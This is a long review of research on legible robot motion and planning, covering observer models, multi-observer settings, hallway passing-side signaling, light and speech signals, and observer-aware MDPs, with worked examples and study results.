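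In an online study, 132 people watched the first three quarters of a robot's path in three segments and said whom the robot was approaching. Legibot's paths had an average legibility score between 0.75 and 0.85, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for an ordinary planner's. Legibot's advantage was clear in the first two segments but had disappeared by the third. The ordinary planner ignores legibility, so it is unclear from this study how much of the gain came from modeling the field of view. Amirian and colleagues warn that Legibot sometimes zigzags to avoid resembling the wrong path.

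Both systems assume a fixed field of view. *In View or Out of View?* (Fu, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) has the robot estimate the person's field of view from their behavior. If a cook goes to fetch a plate although the robot has just put one down nearby, the cook may not have seen that plate. The cook might also want a second plate, so the robot has to infer the cook's task and field of view together. It uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each possible viewing angle after every action the person takes. The robot then predicts how long each action it could take would keep it in sight, and the designer sets whether it prefers to be more or less visible.

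In a study with 12 participants, people completed more than three times as many cooking subtasks with help from a robot that moved into view. In a driving game, they had fewer collisions with cars that deliberately stayed out of view. Fu and colleagues explain that a visible car gives the driver one more thing to think about. The sample is small, and the study varied visibility rather than legibility, but the result is evidence against Legibot's built-in rule that a robot should always try to be seen.

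### When several people are watching

A motion that is clear to one person may be unclear to another. Faria (2023), in *Using Legibility to Improve Interactions with Agents during Multi-User Interactions*, gives the example of a robot that fills glasses in a cafeteria. John and Mary are standing close together, and the robot moves its pitcher straight toward John's glass. From where each stands, the pitcher seems to be coming to them, so both hold out their glasses and collide.

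In *“Me and You Together” Movement Impact in Multi-user Collaboration Tasks* (2017), Faria, Silva and colleagues tested a similar situation with 33 people in groups of three. All three wanted water at the same time, and a Baxter robot filled their cups in random order. Each person had to work out whom the robot was serving, then hold still or move their cup out of the way. After a practice round, every group did one round each with predictable, legible and *hybrid* motion.

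The hybrid robot chose between a predictable and a legible movement before each pour. It made a direct, predictable movement if other cups surrounded the target, if they stood on the side from which its arm would approach, or if there was no doubt about the target. It made a wide, legible movement if the other cups were all on one side and it could approach from the other. In trials before the study, wide movements had confused people more than direct ones when the cups were less than 50 centimeters apart.

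| Motion | Median time to realize "it is for me" | Median time to realize "it is for someone else" | Pours that misled people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 2.63 s | 2.66 s | 6 of 33 |
| Legible | 3.00 s | 1.59 s | 1 of 33 |
| Hybrid | 1.70 s | 1.11 s | 0 of 33 |

People understood the hybrid motion significantly sooner than the predictable or legible motion, whether or not the water was for them. The differences between the predictable and legible motions were not significant. For people who were not the target, the paper reports p = 0.77, which does not match the accompanying statistic. A value of about 0.08 would match, but it would still not meet the study's threshold for significance. The number of misleading pours did not differ significantly among the three motions, and participants had no clear favorite.

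The hybrid robot's advantage presumably came from choosing the right movement for each arrangement of cups, since it had no new way of moving. Faria and colleagues wrote the rules for this choice by hand for one robot and one task. The diffusion model by Jacquet Crétides and colleagues automates a similar choice by switching styles when another goal is nearby.

Faria, Melo and Paiva (2021), in *Understanding Robots*, later replaced the rules with a calculation. They computed a motion's legibility from each person's point of view, as Nikolaidis and colleagues had done for one person, and had the robot maximize the average. In simulation and in a user study, this made the motion clearer to the group on average.

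Averaging scores across observers can hide one person's poor understanding. Two observers with posteriors of 0.9 and 0.3 have the same average as two with 0.6 each, but the one at 0.3 may reach into the robot's path. Taylor and colleagues point out that adding up scores can lead a planner to neglect people with a poor view, while favoring those people can make the motion worse for everyone else. In their restaurant, paths tailored to one diner were often less clear to others at the same table. The planner could not work out the size of this effect from where people sat relative to one another. When two neighbors sat at equal angles from the targeted diner, the path was consistently clearer to the one who could see more of the room.

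Yammanuru and colleagues let the designer give each observer a weight, which can be negative for an observer whose interests oppose the robot's. Their score measures how early a moment is from when the robot enters each person's view, so someone who sees only the last third of the path still gets a signal at the start of that third. The weights make the trade-off between observers explicit, but someone still has to decide whose understanding matters most.

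### When a goal is missing from the robot's list

The robot's list of candidate goals must match the observer's, but in practice the robot's list can be incomplete. Legibot's candidates are the people its camera detects. Its planner therefore leaves out any customer who is outside the camera's view or whom the software fails to recognize, even though that customer may still be wondering whether the robot is bringing their order.

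This kind of omission can make a helpful exaggeration misleading. Suppose a third bottle stands at (2, 4), to the right of the two in the earlier example. It is not on the robot's list, but the observer initially considers all three bottles equally likely. The robot is still reaching for the bottle at (1, 4).

| Position of the hand | Actual goal, as the robot calculates it | Actual goal, for the observer | Third bottle, for the observer |
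|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 2), straight reach | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| (1.5, 2), outward swing | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.52 |

The robot calculates that the swing makes its goal much clearer. To the observer, the swing makes the actual goal seem slightly less likely and the third bottle the most likely. A trust region would not prevent this, since the swing lengthens the path by only 11%. Adding a "something else" hypothesis with a low fixed likelihood would not help much either, because that hypothesis gains probability only when the motion looks strange for every listed goal.

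A longer list would correct this error but leave the robot less room to signal, as in the row of ten cups. According to the summary of Taylor's doctoral work in the CMU Robotics Institute's *PhD Thesis Defense* notice, people may consider many goals at different distances, and a robot must sometimes cross areas where it can hardly indicate its destination. Exaggeration in those areas may wrongly suggest another goal, so the robot should save it for places where it helps.

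A robot cannot tell from its own legibility score that it has misjudged its observer. It uses the same list of goals, cost function and viewpoint to plan the motion and to score it, so an error in any of them affects both. A high score means that the planner found a good path for the observer in its model, who may be very different from the real one.

Studies with people can miss the same error if participants can choose only from the goals on the robot's list. The slider in Taylor and colleagues' study had one table at each end, so participants could not indicate a third destination. Legibot's viewers could at least answer "Not sure". An open question, such as "What is the robot going to do?", would let people name a goal that the researchers had not considered and the robot's list did not include.

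## Which intent should a robot convey, and through which channel?

A robot's list of candidate goals can also contain the wrong kind of goal. When two people meet in a hallway, each needs to know on which side the other will pass, but not where the other is going. A robot whose motion makes only its destination clear doesn't show people on which side it will pass.

*Social Momentum* (2018) proposed that a robot moving among pedestrians should signal how it intends to avoid them. Signaling a destination can also help. *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (2021), a survey, cites work in which motion that indicated a robot's goal reduced the planning effort of a person moving nearby. But this is less useful in a hallway, where a robot coming toward you is obviously heading for the end behind you.

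### Signaling a side instead of a place

The same mathematics applies to intents other than a destination if we change only the set of candidate goals. *On Legible and Predictable Robot Navigation in Multi-Agent Environments* (Bastarache, Nielsen and Smith, 2023) extends both legibility and predictability to goals that change during an encounter, such as which side to pass on. The observer then divides the posterior probability between "left" and "right" instead of between destinations.

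Goyal and colleagues built several signals into the same hallway controller, which compares 250 possible motions over the next three seconds and updates its choice many times a second. In *destination signaling*, the candidate goals are the two ends of the hallway. The straight path is already the most legible, so the reward for legibility does not lead the robot to deviate from it.

In *fixed passing-side signaling*, the candidate goals are two artificial points, one to the left and one to the right of the hallway's end. As in the scene with two bottles, the robot swings toward one point to show that it isn't heading for the other. The researchers assigned the side at random, and the robot kept to it whatever the person did.

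*Adaptive passing-side signaling* uses the same two points but lets the robot change which side it plans to take. The robot also observes the person, using Bayes' rule to estimate from their movement which side they prefer. It then signals that it will take the other side.

The method in Social Momentum (2018) needs no artificial points. It uses the angular momentum of the robot and the person as a pair, which measures at each moment how the line between them is rotating. Seen from above, this line turns counterclockwise as they pass if each keeps to their own right, and clockwise if each keeps to their own left. The sign of the angular momentum therefore gives the passing side, and its size indicates how clearly the two have committed to that side.

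If the robot and the person are heading straight at each other, the angular momentum is zero. At the same speeds, it is four times as large when they approach on parallel lines 40 centimeters apart as when the lines are 10 centimeters apart. The controller rewards motion that increases the angular momentum in its current direction. When a person drifts slightly to one side, the robot moves the opposite way, which makes it clear on which side they will pass each other.

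*Winding Through* (2021) uses a related quantity, the winding number, which adds up the rotation over time. A complete pass is about half a turn. The robot also ignores people already behind it.

The 2018 paper tested Social Momentum mainly in simulation, where it produced less tangled paths than common collision-avoidance methods. In a user study, observers, who were not walking among the robots, tended to find less tangled paths easier to interpret.

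### The hallway experiments

In the first study by Goyal and colleagues, 45 participants walked back and forth along a hallway 2 meters wide and 5.8 meters long, placing colored stickers on an easel at each end as if inspecting a factory. A wheeled Stretch 2 robot drove in the opposite direction on each crossing, so participants met it head-on every time.

Each participant completed five trials of six stickers, one trial with each of the four signaling controllers and one with a controller that avoided collisions but had no legibility term. The order of the controllers varied. The participants came from a university, were 22 years old on average and were fairly familiar with robots.

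After each trial, participants used nine-point scales to rate the robot's competence and how uncomfortable it made them. A motion-capture system tracked their movements. The last two columns of this table come from an analysis the researchers added later.

| Controller | Competence | Discomfort | Conflict-resolution time | Robot's share of avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 5.75 | 2.52 | 1.63 s | 23% |
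| Adaptive passing side | 5.66 | 2.30 | 1.16 s | 19% |
| Fixed passing side | 5.05 | 2.95 | 1.22 s | 18% |
| No legibility | 5.05 | 2.53 | 0.28 s | 14% |
| Destination | 4.62 | 3.09 | 0.08 s | 9% |

Participants rated Social Momentum and adaptive signaling as significantly more competent than the other three. Destination signaling had the lowest mean rating, but it was not significantly lower than fixed signaling or no legibility.

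People's average acceleration, which rises when they have to speed up or slow down abruptly, was highest with destination signaling. The three controllers that signaled a passing side all led to significantly lower acceleration than destination signaling or no legibility, and they did not differ significantly from one another. Unnecessary turning in people's paths did not differ significantly among the five controllers.

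Destination signaling may have done worse than no signaling because its reward discouraged the robot from moving aside. A sideways step makes less progress toward the end of the hallway, so it slightly lowers the posterior probability of that destination. Participants complained that this robot ignored where they were and took the path they were already on.

*Conflict-resolution time* is meant to capture how early the robot and the person settle how they will pass each other. At each moment, the researchers calculated how close the two would come if neither changed speed or direction. They then measured the time from when this predicted distance rose above 0.8 meters and stayed there to when the two were actually closest. At the average walking speed, 1.63 seconds corresponds to a gap of about 2.3 meters between them. With destination signaling, the two were almost side by side before comfortable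 clearance was assured.

Participants rated how quickly and accurately they could tell where the robot was going, and these ratings did not differ significantly among the controllers. Participants may not have consciously noticed that some signals were clearer. The ratings may also have covered the wrong intent, since the robot's destination was obvious in every trial. Asking which side the robot would pass on might have produced a different result.

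The conflict-resolution times are weaker evidence of understanding than they appear. The researchers chose the measure after finding no difference in the ratings. The measure also favors Social Momentum, which rewards the robot for increasing its angular momentum with the person. If both are given equal mass, that momentum is proportional to their relative speed times the distance by which they would miss each other. The measure uses the same predicted distance, so Social Momentum can score well whether or not the person has understood anything.

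### Clear signaling or giving way?

A robot arm that swings outward to show which bottle it will reach for only provides information. A robot that moves to the left in a hallway signals which side it will take, but it also clears the right, so a person could walk more smoothly because of the extra room, without inferring the robot's intent.

Fixed passing-side signaling partly separates the effect of signaling early from the effect of accommodating the person. The separation is only partial because the robot chose its side at random, so it often took the side the person would have preferred. It resolved conflicts more than four times as early as the controller without legibility and led to lower acceleration, which is the study's best evidence that an early signal helps even when the robot doesn't accommodate the person.

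But participants rated the fixed robot no more competent than the one without legibility. Some said it felt aimless or didn't adapt to how they walked. The adaptive robot used the same kind of signal and resolved conflicts no earlier, yet participants rated it significantly higher, and one praised it for giving them space. An early signal may be enough to help people move more smoothly, while their opinion of the robot depends more on whether it responds to them.

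The separation is incomplete because even the fixed robot did 18% of the avoiding, compared with 14% for the robot without legibility. Goyal and colleagues also tuned each controller separately. Social Momentum swerved the widest and earliest, so some of its advantage may come from a stronger setting rather than from using angular momentum.

Social convention is less likely to explain the results, because fixed signaling followed the custom only about half the time and still led to smoother walking than destination signaling or no legibility. Overall, both parties ended up on the same customary side in 69% of encounters. The share was 81% with destination signaling and 76% without legibility, because the person chose the side in those conditions.

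In *Overlapping Social Navigation Principles*, Ikeda, Higger and colleagues treat the effects of social norms, perceived safety and legibility as interdependent. To isolate legibility, an experimenter could keep the robot's path the same in every trial but have the robot signal early, for example with a light, which side it will pass on in only some trials.

### Pedestrians who are distracted

According to the observer model, a distracted person should learn less from a motion than an attentive person would. But Goyal and colleagues expected legible motion to be more useful when people are distracted, because they would rely more on an obvious signal.

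For their second study, they recruited another 45 people, who did the sticker task while listening to a spoken passage and answering questions about it on a phone. They tested the two controllers with the highest competence ratings and the one without legibility, and compared the results with those of the undistracted participants in the first study.

The distraction raised average ratings of mental demand from 4.1 to 8.6 on a 21-point scale and reduced walking speed from 1.11 to 0.96 meters per second. Ratings of the robot no longer differed significantly among the controllers. But people still accelerated less when the robot signaled its side, and the difference between Social Momentum and no legibility was significant. Conflict-resolution times were 2.35 seconds with Social Momentum, 1.78 with adaptive signaling and 0.81 without legibility, and all three differences were significant.

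Distraction did not significantly change the size of the benefit, so the results do not support the prediction that legible motion would matter more when people are distracted. They suggest that people can benefit from a robot's motion even when they are too distracted to notice that one controller is better than another. Social Momentum reduced acceleration about twice as much for people walking fast as for people walking slowly, although the overall test for an effect of speed was not significant.

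All three conflict-resolution times were longer than in the first study, which would mean that distracted people settled the encounter sooner. Their slower walking accounts for only about a tenth of the original times. The robot's share of the avoidance also rose, from 14% to 20% without legibility, so part of the increase in times probably reflects what the robot did rather than what people understood.

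The robot's top speed was 0.33 meters per second, less than a third of normal walking pace. These results may not apply to faster robots, because someone looking at a phone near one would have less time to react and would risk a worse injury.

### Showing a belief about the user's goal

An assistive robot arm for someone with a motor impairment may have no goal of its own, so it needs to convey its belief about the user's goal, as in the joystick system by Liu and colleagues.

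The robot in that system starts with a probability for each object on the table and updates it after every joystick movement. It assumes that people usually choose movements that bring the arm closer to their goal without much effort. It uses the same assumption to choose motion that distinguishes the most probable object from the others.

How strongly the robot moves the arm is meant to show its confidence. The actual motion is a weighted average of the user's command and the robot's own choice:

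motion = β × user's command + (1 − β) × robot's action

Here β is the user's share of control. It is 0.6 while the robot's confidence in its best guess is 60% or less. It falls to a minimum of 0.2 as the robot becomes more confident and the arm gets closer to the object. If the user releases the joystick, the robot takes over completely.

In the experiment with the real arm and two nearby boxes, the 15 participants rated legible assistance as more intuitive than ordinary assistance (8.3 versus 5.1 out of 10) and rated the collaboration higher with it (8.2 versus 5.3).

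These results support showing which goal the robot has inferred, but they provide little evidence that people can tell how confident it is. Both kinds of assistance used the same rule for β, and participants did not estimate the robot's confidence. The rule would also make confidence hard to estimate, because the user keeps 40% of the control both when the robot is 80% confident and close to the object and when it is completely confident but nearly half the length of the workspace away.

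The robot's chosen direction is just as emphatic when its confidence is low. Even if it barely favors one of two boxes, it chooses an action that points clearly to that box, and this action still determines 40% of the motion.

Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong. Legible motion could reveal the mistake sooner, but the robot would also have most of the control. With β at 0.2, the arm would at first continue toward the wrong object at 60% of its top speed even if the user pushed the joystick fully in the opposite direction. The robot would have to lower its confidence in response before the user could turn the arm around. For someone with limited strength or dexterity, this case matters at least as much as the average saving in joystick input.

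### Lights, displays, sound and speech

A robot can also use a *dedicated signal*, such as a light or a spoken phrase, whose only purpose is to communicate. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) compared several channels on the same robot, a four-legged Spot. In an online study, they showed 210 people ten videos each, from a set of 78, and asked what the robot would do next. The videos lasted about ten seconds and showed the robot at a crosswalk, turning, passing someone or starting to move.

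Without any signal, people chose the correct answer out of six about 14% of the time. Body motion, such as leaning to one side, extending an arm or crouching to give way, raised this to 44%. Accuracy was 58% with lights, 82% with speech and 88% with text on a display.

Body motion also slightly lowered people's confidence, from about 4.7 to 4.2 on a seven-point scale, even though it made them right three times as often. Mean confidence was above 5.5 with speech or text. Body motion therefore met only part of the definition of legibility. Differences in trust were not significant.

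The comparison favors words. A phrase such as "turning left" almost repeats one of the possible answers, so it takes little inference to understand. The researchers also made the display large and clearly visible in the videos. They kept the robot's path the same within each scenario and did not optimize its postures for legibility, so the 44% does not measure how well an exaggerated path would have worked.

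In *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026) compared two sets of signals on a wheeled robot. One used only a strip of colored LEDs. The other used a small humanoid robot, mounted on top like a driver, that spoke, gestured and turned its head. The researchers analyzed responses from 97 people who watched videos online and 139 visitors who saw the robot in a Munich museum.

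Here, "legibility" means that people correctly interpret a message, whether or not it concerns motion. These are the shares of correct answers for three messages:

| Message | LEDs | Speech, gestures and gaze |
|---|---|---|
| The robot is about to turn | 33% | 77% |
| The robot wants attention | 39% | 85% |
| An error has occurred | 77% | 91% |

The LEDs conveyed errors best, probably because people already associate red lights with faults. A moving yellow light worked poorly as a turn signal, even though it imitated car turn signals. The test was also easier than a real encounter, because people only had to recognize that the robot would turn, while a pedestrian would also need to know which way.

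Across all messages and both packages, average accuracy was 65% online but only 35% in the museum. The drop was larger for the LEDs. Schreiter and colleagues mention noise, distractions and different viewing angles as likely causes. Cohen and colleagues also warn that online videos may overstate how well dedicated signals work, so their 88% for text could be much lower on a busy sidewalk.

Much of the meaning of the humanoid's messages came from speech. When an obstacle blocked the robot's way, 54% of people recognized an error if the humanoid spoke and pointed, compared with 28% if it only gestured and 77% if the signal was a red light. These scores depend partly on which answer the researchers counted as correct. The spoken message asked people to clear the way, so someone who interpreted it as a request for attention was close to right.

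### When signals agree or contradict each other

A robot can combine channels, for example by leaning left while a light flashes on its left side. Cohen and colleagues found that matching signals did not improve accuracy over speech, text or lights alone, but did produce the highest confidence, about 6.1 out of 7. If people can already read "turning left" on a display, a lean to the left adds little information but may reassure them.

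Other videos showed conflicting signals, such as a display indicating a right turn while the body leaned left. Confidence was lower than with matching signals, and it fell more when body motion conflicted with a dedicated signal than when two dedicated signals conflicted. Even then, confidence was no lower than for videos with no signal, and trust fell only slightly.

That small effect is concerning. Someone who sees contradictory signals has more reason to doubt than someone who sees none, because at least one must be wrong. If people stay just as confident, they may act on the wrong one. Average confidence does not show which signal they would follow. The museum study did not include contradictory signals.

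### When a dedicated signal is better than altered motion

A dedicated signal has the clearest advantage when the message isn't about where the robot is going. A robot can't change its path to show that a sensor has failed or that it needs someone to move a box. The high recognition rate for a red light suggests that even a simple signal is enough for some of these messages, provided people already know the convention. Schreiter and colleagues recommend simple lights for a robot's status and a combination of channels for its intentions.

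An explicit signal, such as speech or a light, works better than motion before the robot moves, because a stationary robot has no path to interpret. A robot waiting at a crosswalk can announce that it is letting a pedestrian go first, but through motion alone it could show this only by staying still. Explicit signals are also better when every available path is ambiguous. A robot reaching for the middle one of three bottles cannot make its goal clear by swinging to either side, but it could name the bottle or shine a light on it. A light is also useful in a tight space because it takes up less room than a swerve.

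Speech and text require a shared language, and noise can make speech hard to hear. A display works only for people who can see and read it. Lights and motion don't require a shared language. Motion also needs no extra hardware, but it has to be visible.

When a robot is already approaching someone, moving over early shows which side it will pass on and also makes room for the person. If the robot instead says "passing on your left" but continues down the middle of the hallway, the person has to move out of its way.

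## How does the idea extend from paths to sequences of decisions?

A robot that clears a kitchen has to decide what to pick up first, which room to enter next and whether to open the dishwasher before or after collecting the plates. These decisions can reveal its goal even if each of its movements is direct. Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025), in *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, give the example of two people assembling a cabinet with drawers. If one gathers all the frame pieces before putting any together, the other can tell that the frame is taken care of and start on the drawers.

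The usual model of such a task is a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. At every moment the task is in some *state*, such as the positions of the robot and the dishes. The agent chooses an *action*, and the model gives the chance of each possible next state, since a robot that lifts a plate may drop it. Each action also earns a *reward*, a number positive for what the designer wants and negative for effort or damage. "Markov" means that these chances and rewards depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

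A *policy* says which action the agent takes in each state, and the best policy earns the most reward on average over the whole task. Planners often find it by calculating a *Q-value* for every action in every state. This is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. If the only rewards are costs, the Q-value is minus the cost of the step and of the best way to continue, so it plays the part that cost-to-go played for continuous paths. The observer model carries over as well:

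P(action | state, goal) ∝ exp(β × Q-value of the action for that goal)

Here β sets how strongly the observer expects the robot to take the best action. An action is legible if it is likely under the policy for the robot's actual goal and unlikely under the policies for the other goals.

### An efficient step and an informative step

Suppose a robot moves on a grid with three columns and four rows. It starts in the middle of the bottom row, and its goal is the top right corner, but the observer thinks the top left corner is just as likely. Each step up, left or right costs 1, except that stepping onto the bottom right cell costs 2 because the floor there is rough. With β = 1, the three possible first steps compare as follows:

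| First step | Total cost, right goal | Total cost, left goal | Probability of step, right goal | Probability of step, left goal | Posterior, right goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 4 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Right | 5 | 7 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.91 |
| Left | 6 | 4 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.16 |

Going up is the efficient step whether the goal is in the left corner or the right, so the observer learns little from it. The observer learns more from going right, because that step wastes one unit if the goal is on the right and three if it is on the left. This makes the step about ten times as likely when the goal is on the right. The joystick system by Liu and colleagues uses a ratio of this kind to choose its actions.

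### Judging each action alone

The Policy Legible MDP, which Faria, Melo and Paiva (2022) introduced in *Guess what I'm doing*, turns this comparison into a reward. The planner first solves one ordinary MDP for each candidate goal. It then replaces the task's reward with a *legible reward*, the probability of the actual goal given the present state and action. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, write it like this, for equal priors:

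legible reward = exp(β × Q for the actual goal) / [sum over all candidate goals of exp(β × Q for that goal)]

In the example, the legible reward is 0.50 for going up, 0.88 for going right and 0.12 for going left. The planner searches for the policy with the highest total reward over the whole task, so it may include an uninformative step that leads to more informative ones.

These numbers differ from the posteriors in the table because the formula compares Q-values without first converting them into action probabilities. A nearby goal therefore looks likely whatever the robot does. If we move the left goal down two cells, the posterior for the right goal after a step to the right is still 0.91, but the legible reward for that step falls to 0.50.

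The formula also ignores everything that happened before the present step. This makes planning much easier, because the problem remains an ordinary MDP, which standard methods solve in a reasonable time. Faria and colleagues report that the method finds equally legible solutions faster than its competitors. Ignoring the past also suits an observer who looks up mid-task and sees only the current action.

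An observer who has watched from the start can combine the evidence from each step. If the robot steps right and then up, the posterior for the right goal rises from 0.91 to 0.95. Each step earns the same legible reward, 0.88, even though the observer has little left to learn by the second. For continuous paths, by contrast, the incentive to exaggerate weakens as the observer becomes sure.

Effort doesn't count in the legible reward either, except through what the observer can infer from it. Liu, Pan and colleagues note that it is hard to guarantee that an agent following such a policy will always reach its goal.

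### Rewarding the observer's belief

Another approach tracks the observer's beliefs and makes the reward depend on them. Miura and Zilberstein (2021) call their version an *observer-aware MDP* in *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity*. The designer specifies a set of hypotheses about the agent, a rule for how the observer's belief changes with each action, and a reward for each belief. To make behavior legible, the designer can lower the reward as the observer's belief gets further from certainty about the actual goal.

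One example is a maze from the experiments by Baker and colleagues. At the start, the chance of a step south is about 0.08 for an agent going to goal A and 0.05 for one going to goal B. The step is unlikely in either case, but a legible agent going to A takes it because it is even less likely for an agent going to B.

The hypotheses can be about things other than destinations. A pedestrian at a crosswalk may wonder whether an approaching car is aware of them, and the most legible policy for an aware car is to brake at once until it stops. In another example, an agent shows that it can lift an awkwardly shaped block by picking it up and putting it down again.

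The framework can also include the hypothesis that the agent is acting at random. When Miura and Zilberstein penalized the agent for making this hypothesis more probable, it took a smaller detour in the maze. The penalty works like the "something else" hypothesis in the bottle example.

### Why planning for beliefs is hard

In an ordinary MDP, the planner needs only one best action for each state. When the reward depends on an observer's belief, the best action in the same cell of a maze can differ, because an observer who saw one route may already know the goal while an observer who saw another does not. The planner therefore has to consider histories, and an agent with four actions at each step has about a trillion possible sequences of 20 steps.

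Miura and Zilberstein proved that this difficulty comes from the problem itself, not just from current algorithms. They considered an observer who uses Bayes' rule and asked whether any policy can reach a given score within a fixed number of steps. This problem is *PSPACE-complete*, which means it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but no limit on time. Computer scientists believe that no fast method solves all such problems.

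The proof treats the agent's choices as answers to yes-or-no questions. Each "no" makes the observer rule out one hypothesis, so the final belief records all the answers. The reward can then depend on whether those answers satisfy a complicated logical formula, which makes finding the best policy as hard as solving the formula. The problem remains hard even if nothing happens by chance and the agent must always do the same thing in the same state.

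The problem would be even harder if the model didn't assume that the observer only watches, that everyone can see everything, and that the planner knows how the observer reasons. A more general model would let the observer act too, with each side reasoning about the other.

A worst-case result doesn't rule out good solutions to particular problems. In Miura and Zilberstein's tests, an exact search exceeded the one-hour limit or ran out of memory on some maze and car problems. A method that samples possible futures improved on the ordinary policy in every problem but one, where the ordinary policy was already the best. Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein (2024), in *Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs*, later divided the range of possible beliefs into a regular grid, which limits the number the planner has to consider.

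### When the observer sees only part of the behavior

*Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) drops the assumption that the observer sees everything. The agent knows what the observer has seen, so it can still work out what the observer believes. What the observer is trying to infer may also change during the task, as when it is the agent's next action or a goal that the agent switches halfway through. The extended problem is in the same complexity class as the original.

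In one of the simulated mazes used to test the model, the agent had three possible goals, and the observer could see only a single row of cells. When the goal was on the left, the agent went to the leftmost visible cell and then came back to it several times before continuing. Each appearance and disappearance gave the observer more evidence for the left goal. The agent did not go back and forth when the rest of the path was short, since the observer would soon see it arrive anyway.

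In another maze, the observer had only a 50% chance of noticing the agent in each visible cell. The agent chose a longer route with more visible cells, whereas it took the shortest route when the observer was reliable.

These policies beat the shortest path on the model's own measure. The score for the left goal, which combines legibility with a small penalty for each move, improved from −4.12 to −3.59, while the movement penalty alone rose from 0.13 to 0.15. But no people watched the agent, and someone who saw a robot appear in the same doorway again and again might think it was lost.

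### Why legible plans can go in circles

Repetition of this kind also appears in planning with symbolic actions, such as "load the truck" or "stack block R on block A". In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström (2026) had an ordinary planner produce up to 200 different plans for the same goal. Their program scored each plan by averaging how well a simulated observer could identify the goal after each step, then subtracting a penalty for the plan's length.

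They tried this on nine standard planning problems, each with four candidate goals. The table compares the selected plans with the most efficient one in five of these problems, when the observer saw every action. A value of 1 means no change.

| Problem | Legibility, no penalty | Length, no penalty | Legibility, moderate penalty | Length, moderate penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 3.08 | 3.21 | 1.43 | 1.17 |
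| Stacking blocks | 2.44 | 6.24 | 1.24 | 2.54 |
| Ferry | 1.58 | 1.30 | 1.16 | 1.08 |
| Grid navigation | 1.03 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| Intrusion detection | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without a penalty, the planner favored plans with loops of actions in the logistics and block problems, and plans for stacking blocks became more than six times as long. One likely reason is that every step counts equally in the average, so adding steps after the goal has become clear can raise a plan's score.

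The moderate penalty worked well in logistics, where legibility rose by 43% and plans were 17% longer. With the same penalty, grid plans were 22% longer with no measurable gain in legibility. A penalty ten times as strong removed nearly all the extra length and nearly all the extra legibility. Designers would therefore need to set the penalty separately for each kind of task. They would also need to test it on people, since the scores are based only on a simulated observer.

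Liu, Pan and colleagues tried to prevent loops by adding a bonus to an agent's ordinary task reward whenever the other agents' belief moves closer to the truth, and subtracting the same amount when it moves away. A loop that leaves the belief where it began should then earn no net bonus.

This works only if the observer draws the same conclusion every time the agent is in the same state. An observer who accumulates evidence can draw a different conclusion on a later visit, which is why the agent in the maze by Lepers and colleagues could gain by returning to the same cell. The calculation is also slightly off if later rewards count for less than earlier ones, as they do in many MDPs, because an agent could then gain by making its goal clear early in a loop and obscuring it again later.

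### Plans whose remainder is predictable

Observers often already know a robot's goal. If a household robot helping with dinner picks up a knife, you can infer from its legible behavior that it is going to slice the vegetables. You may still want to know the order in which it will cut them, so that you can wash the next one in time. Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), who use this example in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, call a plan *t-predictable* if an observer who knows the overall goal can infer the rest of the plan from its first *t* actions.

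The measure is a probability:

t-predictability = P(remaining actions | start, goal, first t actions)

If *t* is zero, this is ordinary predictability, because the observer must guess the whole plan from the goal alone. For larger values, the observer still expects low-cost behavior, so the probability of each way to finish the plan depends on its cost relative to the alternatives.

Suppose a robot has to visit several places. After one first stop, the two best ways to finish are 10.0 and 10.2 meters long. If we ignore the other routes and set β to 1 per meter, the observer gives the shorter one a probability of 0.55. After a different first stop, the two best routes are 10.5 and 13 meters long, and the shorter one gets a probability of 0.92. The robot chooses the second option, traveling a little farther so that one way to continue is clearly better than the others.

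A planner that optimizes for legibility has a fixed goal and chooses a beginning that reveals it. A t-predictable planner also chooses how the plan ends, looking for an end that is easy to convey and a beginning that conveys it.

In an online experiment, 200 people watched robots visit zero, one or two targets out of five or six, and then clicked on the rest in the order they expected the robot to visit them. Each person saw three robots, one planning for an observer who would see zero targets visited, one for an observer who would see one, and one for an observer who would see two. The model's predicted success rates correlated at 0.87 with people's success rates. People predicted best when they saw the number of targets the robot had planned for, although when they saw two, they did not do significantly better with the robot that had planned for two than with the one that had planned for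 one. Fisac and colleagues selected layouts where the theoretical gain was large, so the benefit in ordinary layouts is probably smaller.

The robot that planned for two observed targets also annoyed people. The cost of the first *t* actions does not affect t-predictability, so this robot could waste its first two moves as long as the rest was obvious. Some participants found its starting points weird or misleading. Even among those who saw two targets, the robot that had planned for one received the best final rankings.

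The researchers then had 14 people work with a real robot that visited five targets projected on the floor. Participants steered a small ball-shaped robot to the third, fourth and fifth targets, and had to reach each one before the other robot did. They succeeded significantly more often when the other robot used a 1-predictable plan instead of the shortest route, and 12 of the 14 preferred it. In this task, people could act early on what they had inferred, and doing so helped the team.

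The observer-aware framework can represent this kind of predictability in principle, but it would need a separate hypothesis for every possible plan. Lepers and colleagues instead reward the agent when the observer guesses its next action correctly. With that reward alone, their agent never reached its destination in one of the mazes. It stayed in a hidden corner and kept trying to go down, while the observer, who thought it was somewhere else, kept correctly predicting "down". Adding a penalty for each move solved the problem.

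### Legible leaders in teams

A team gains from legibility if it saves the followers more effort than it adds for the leader. Liu, Pan and colleagues illustrate this with two agents that have to meet at one of several exits, but only the leader knows which one. If the leader takes the shortest route, the follower can't distinguish between two exits for the first five steps and has to trail behind, so the two agents need 18 moves in total. If the leader takes a longer but clearer route, the follower can use a shortcut, and the total falls to 16.

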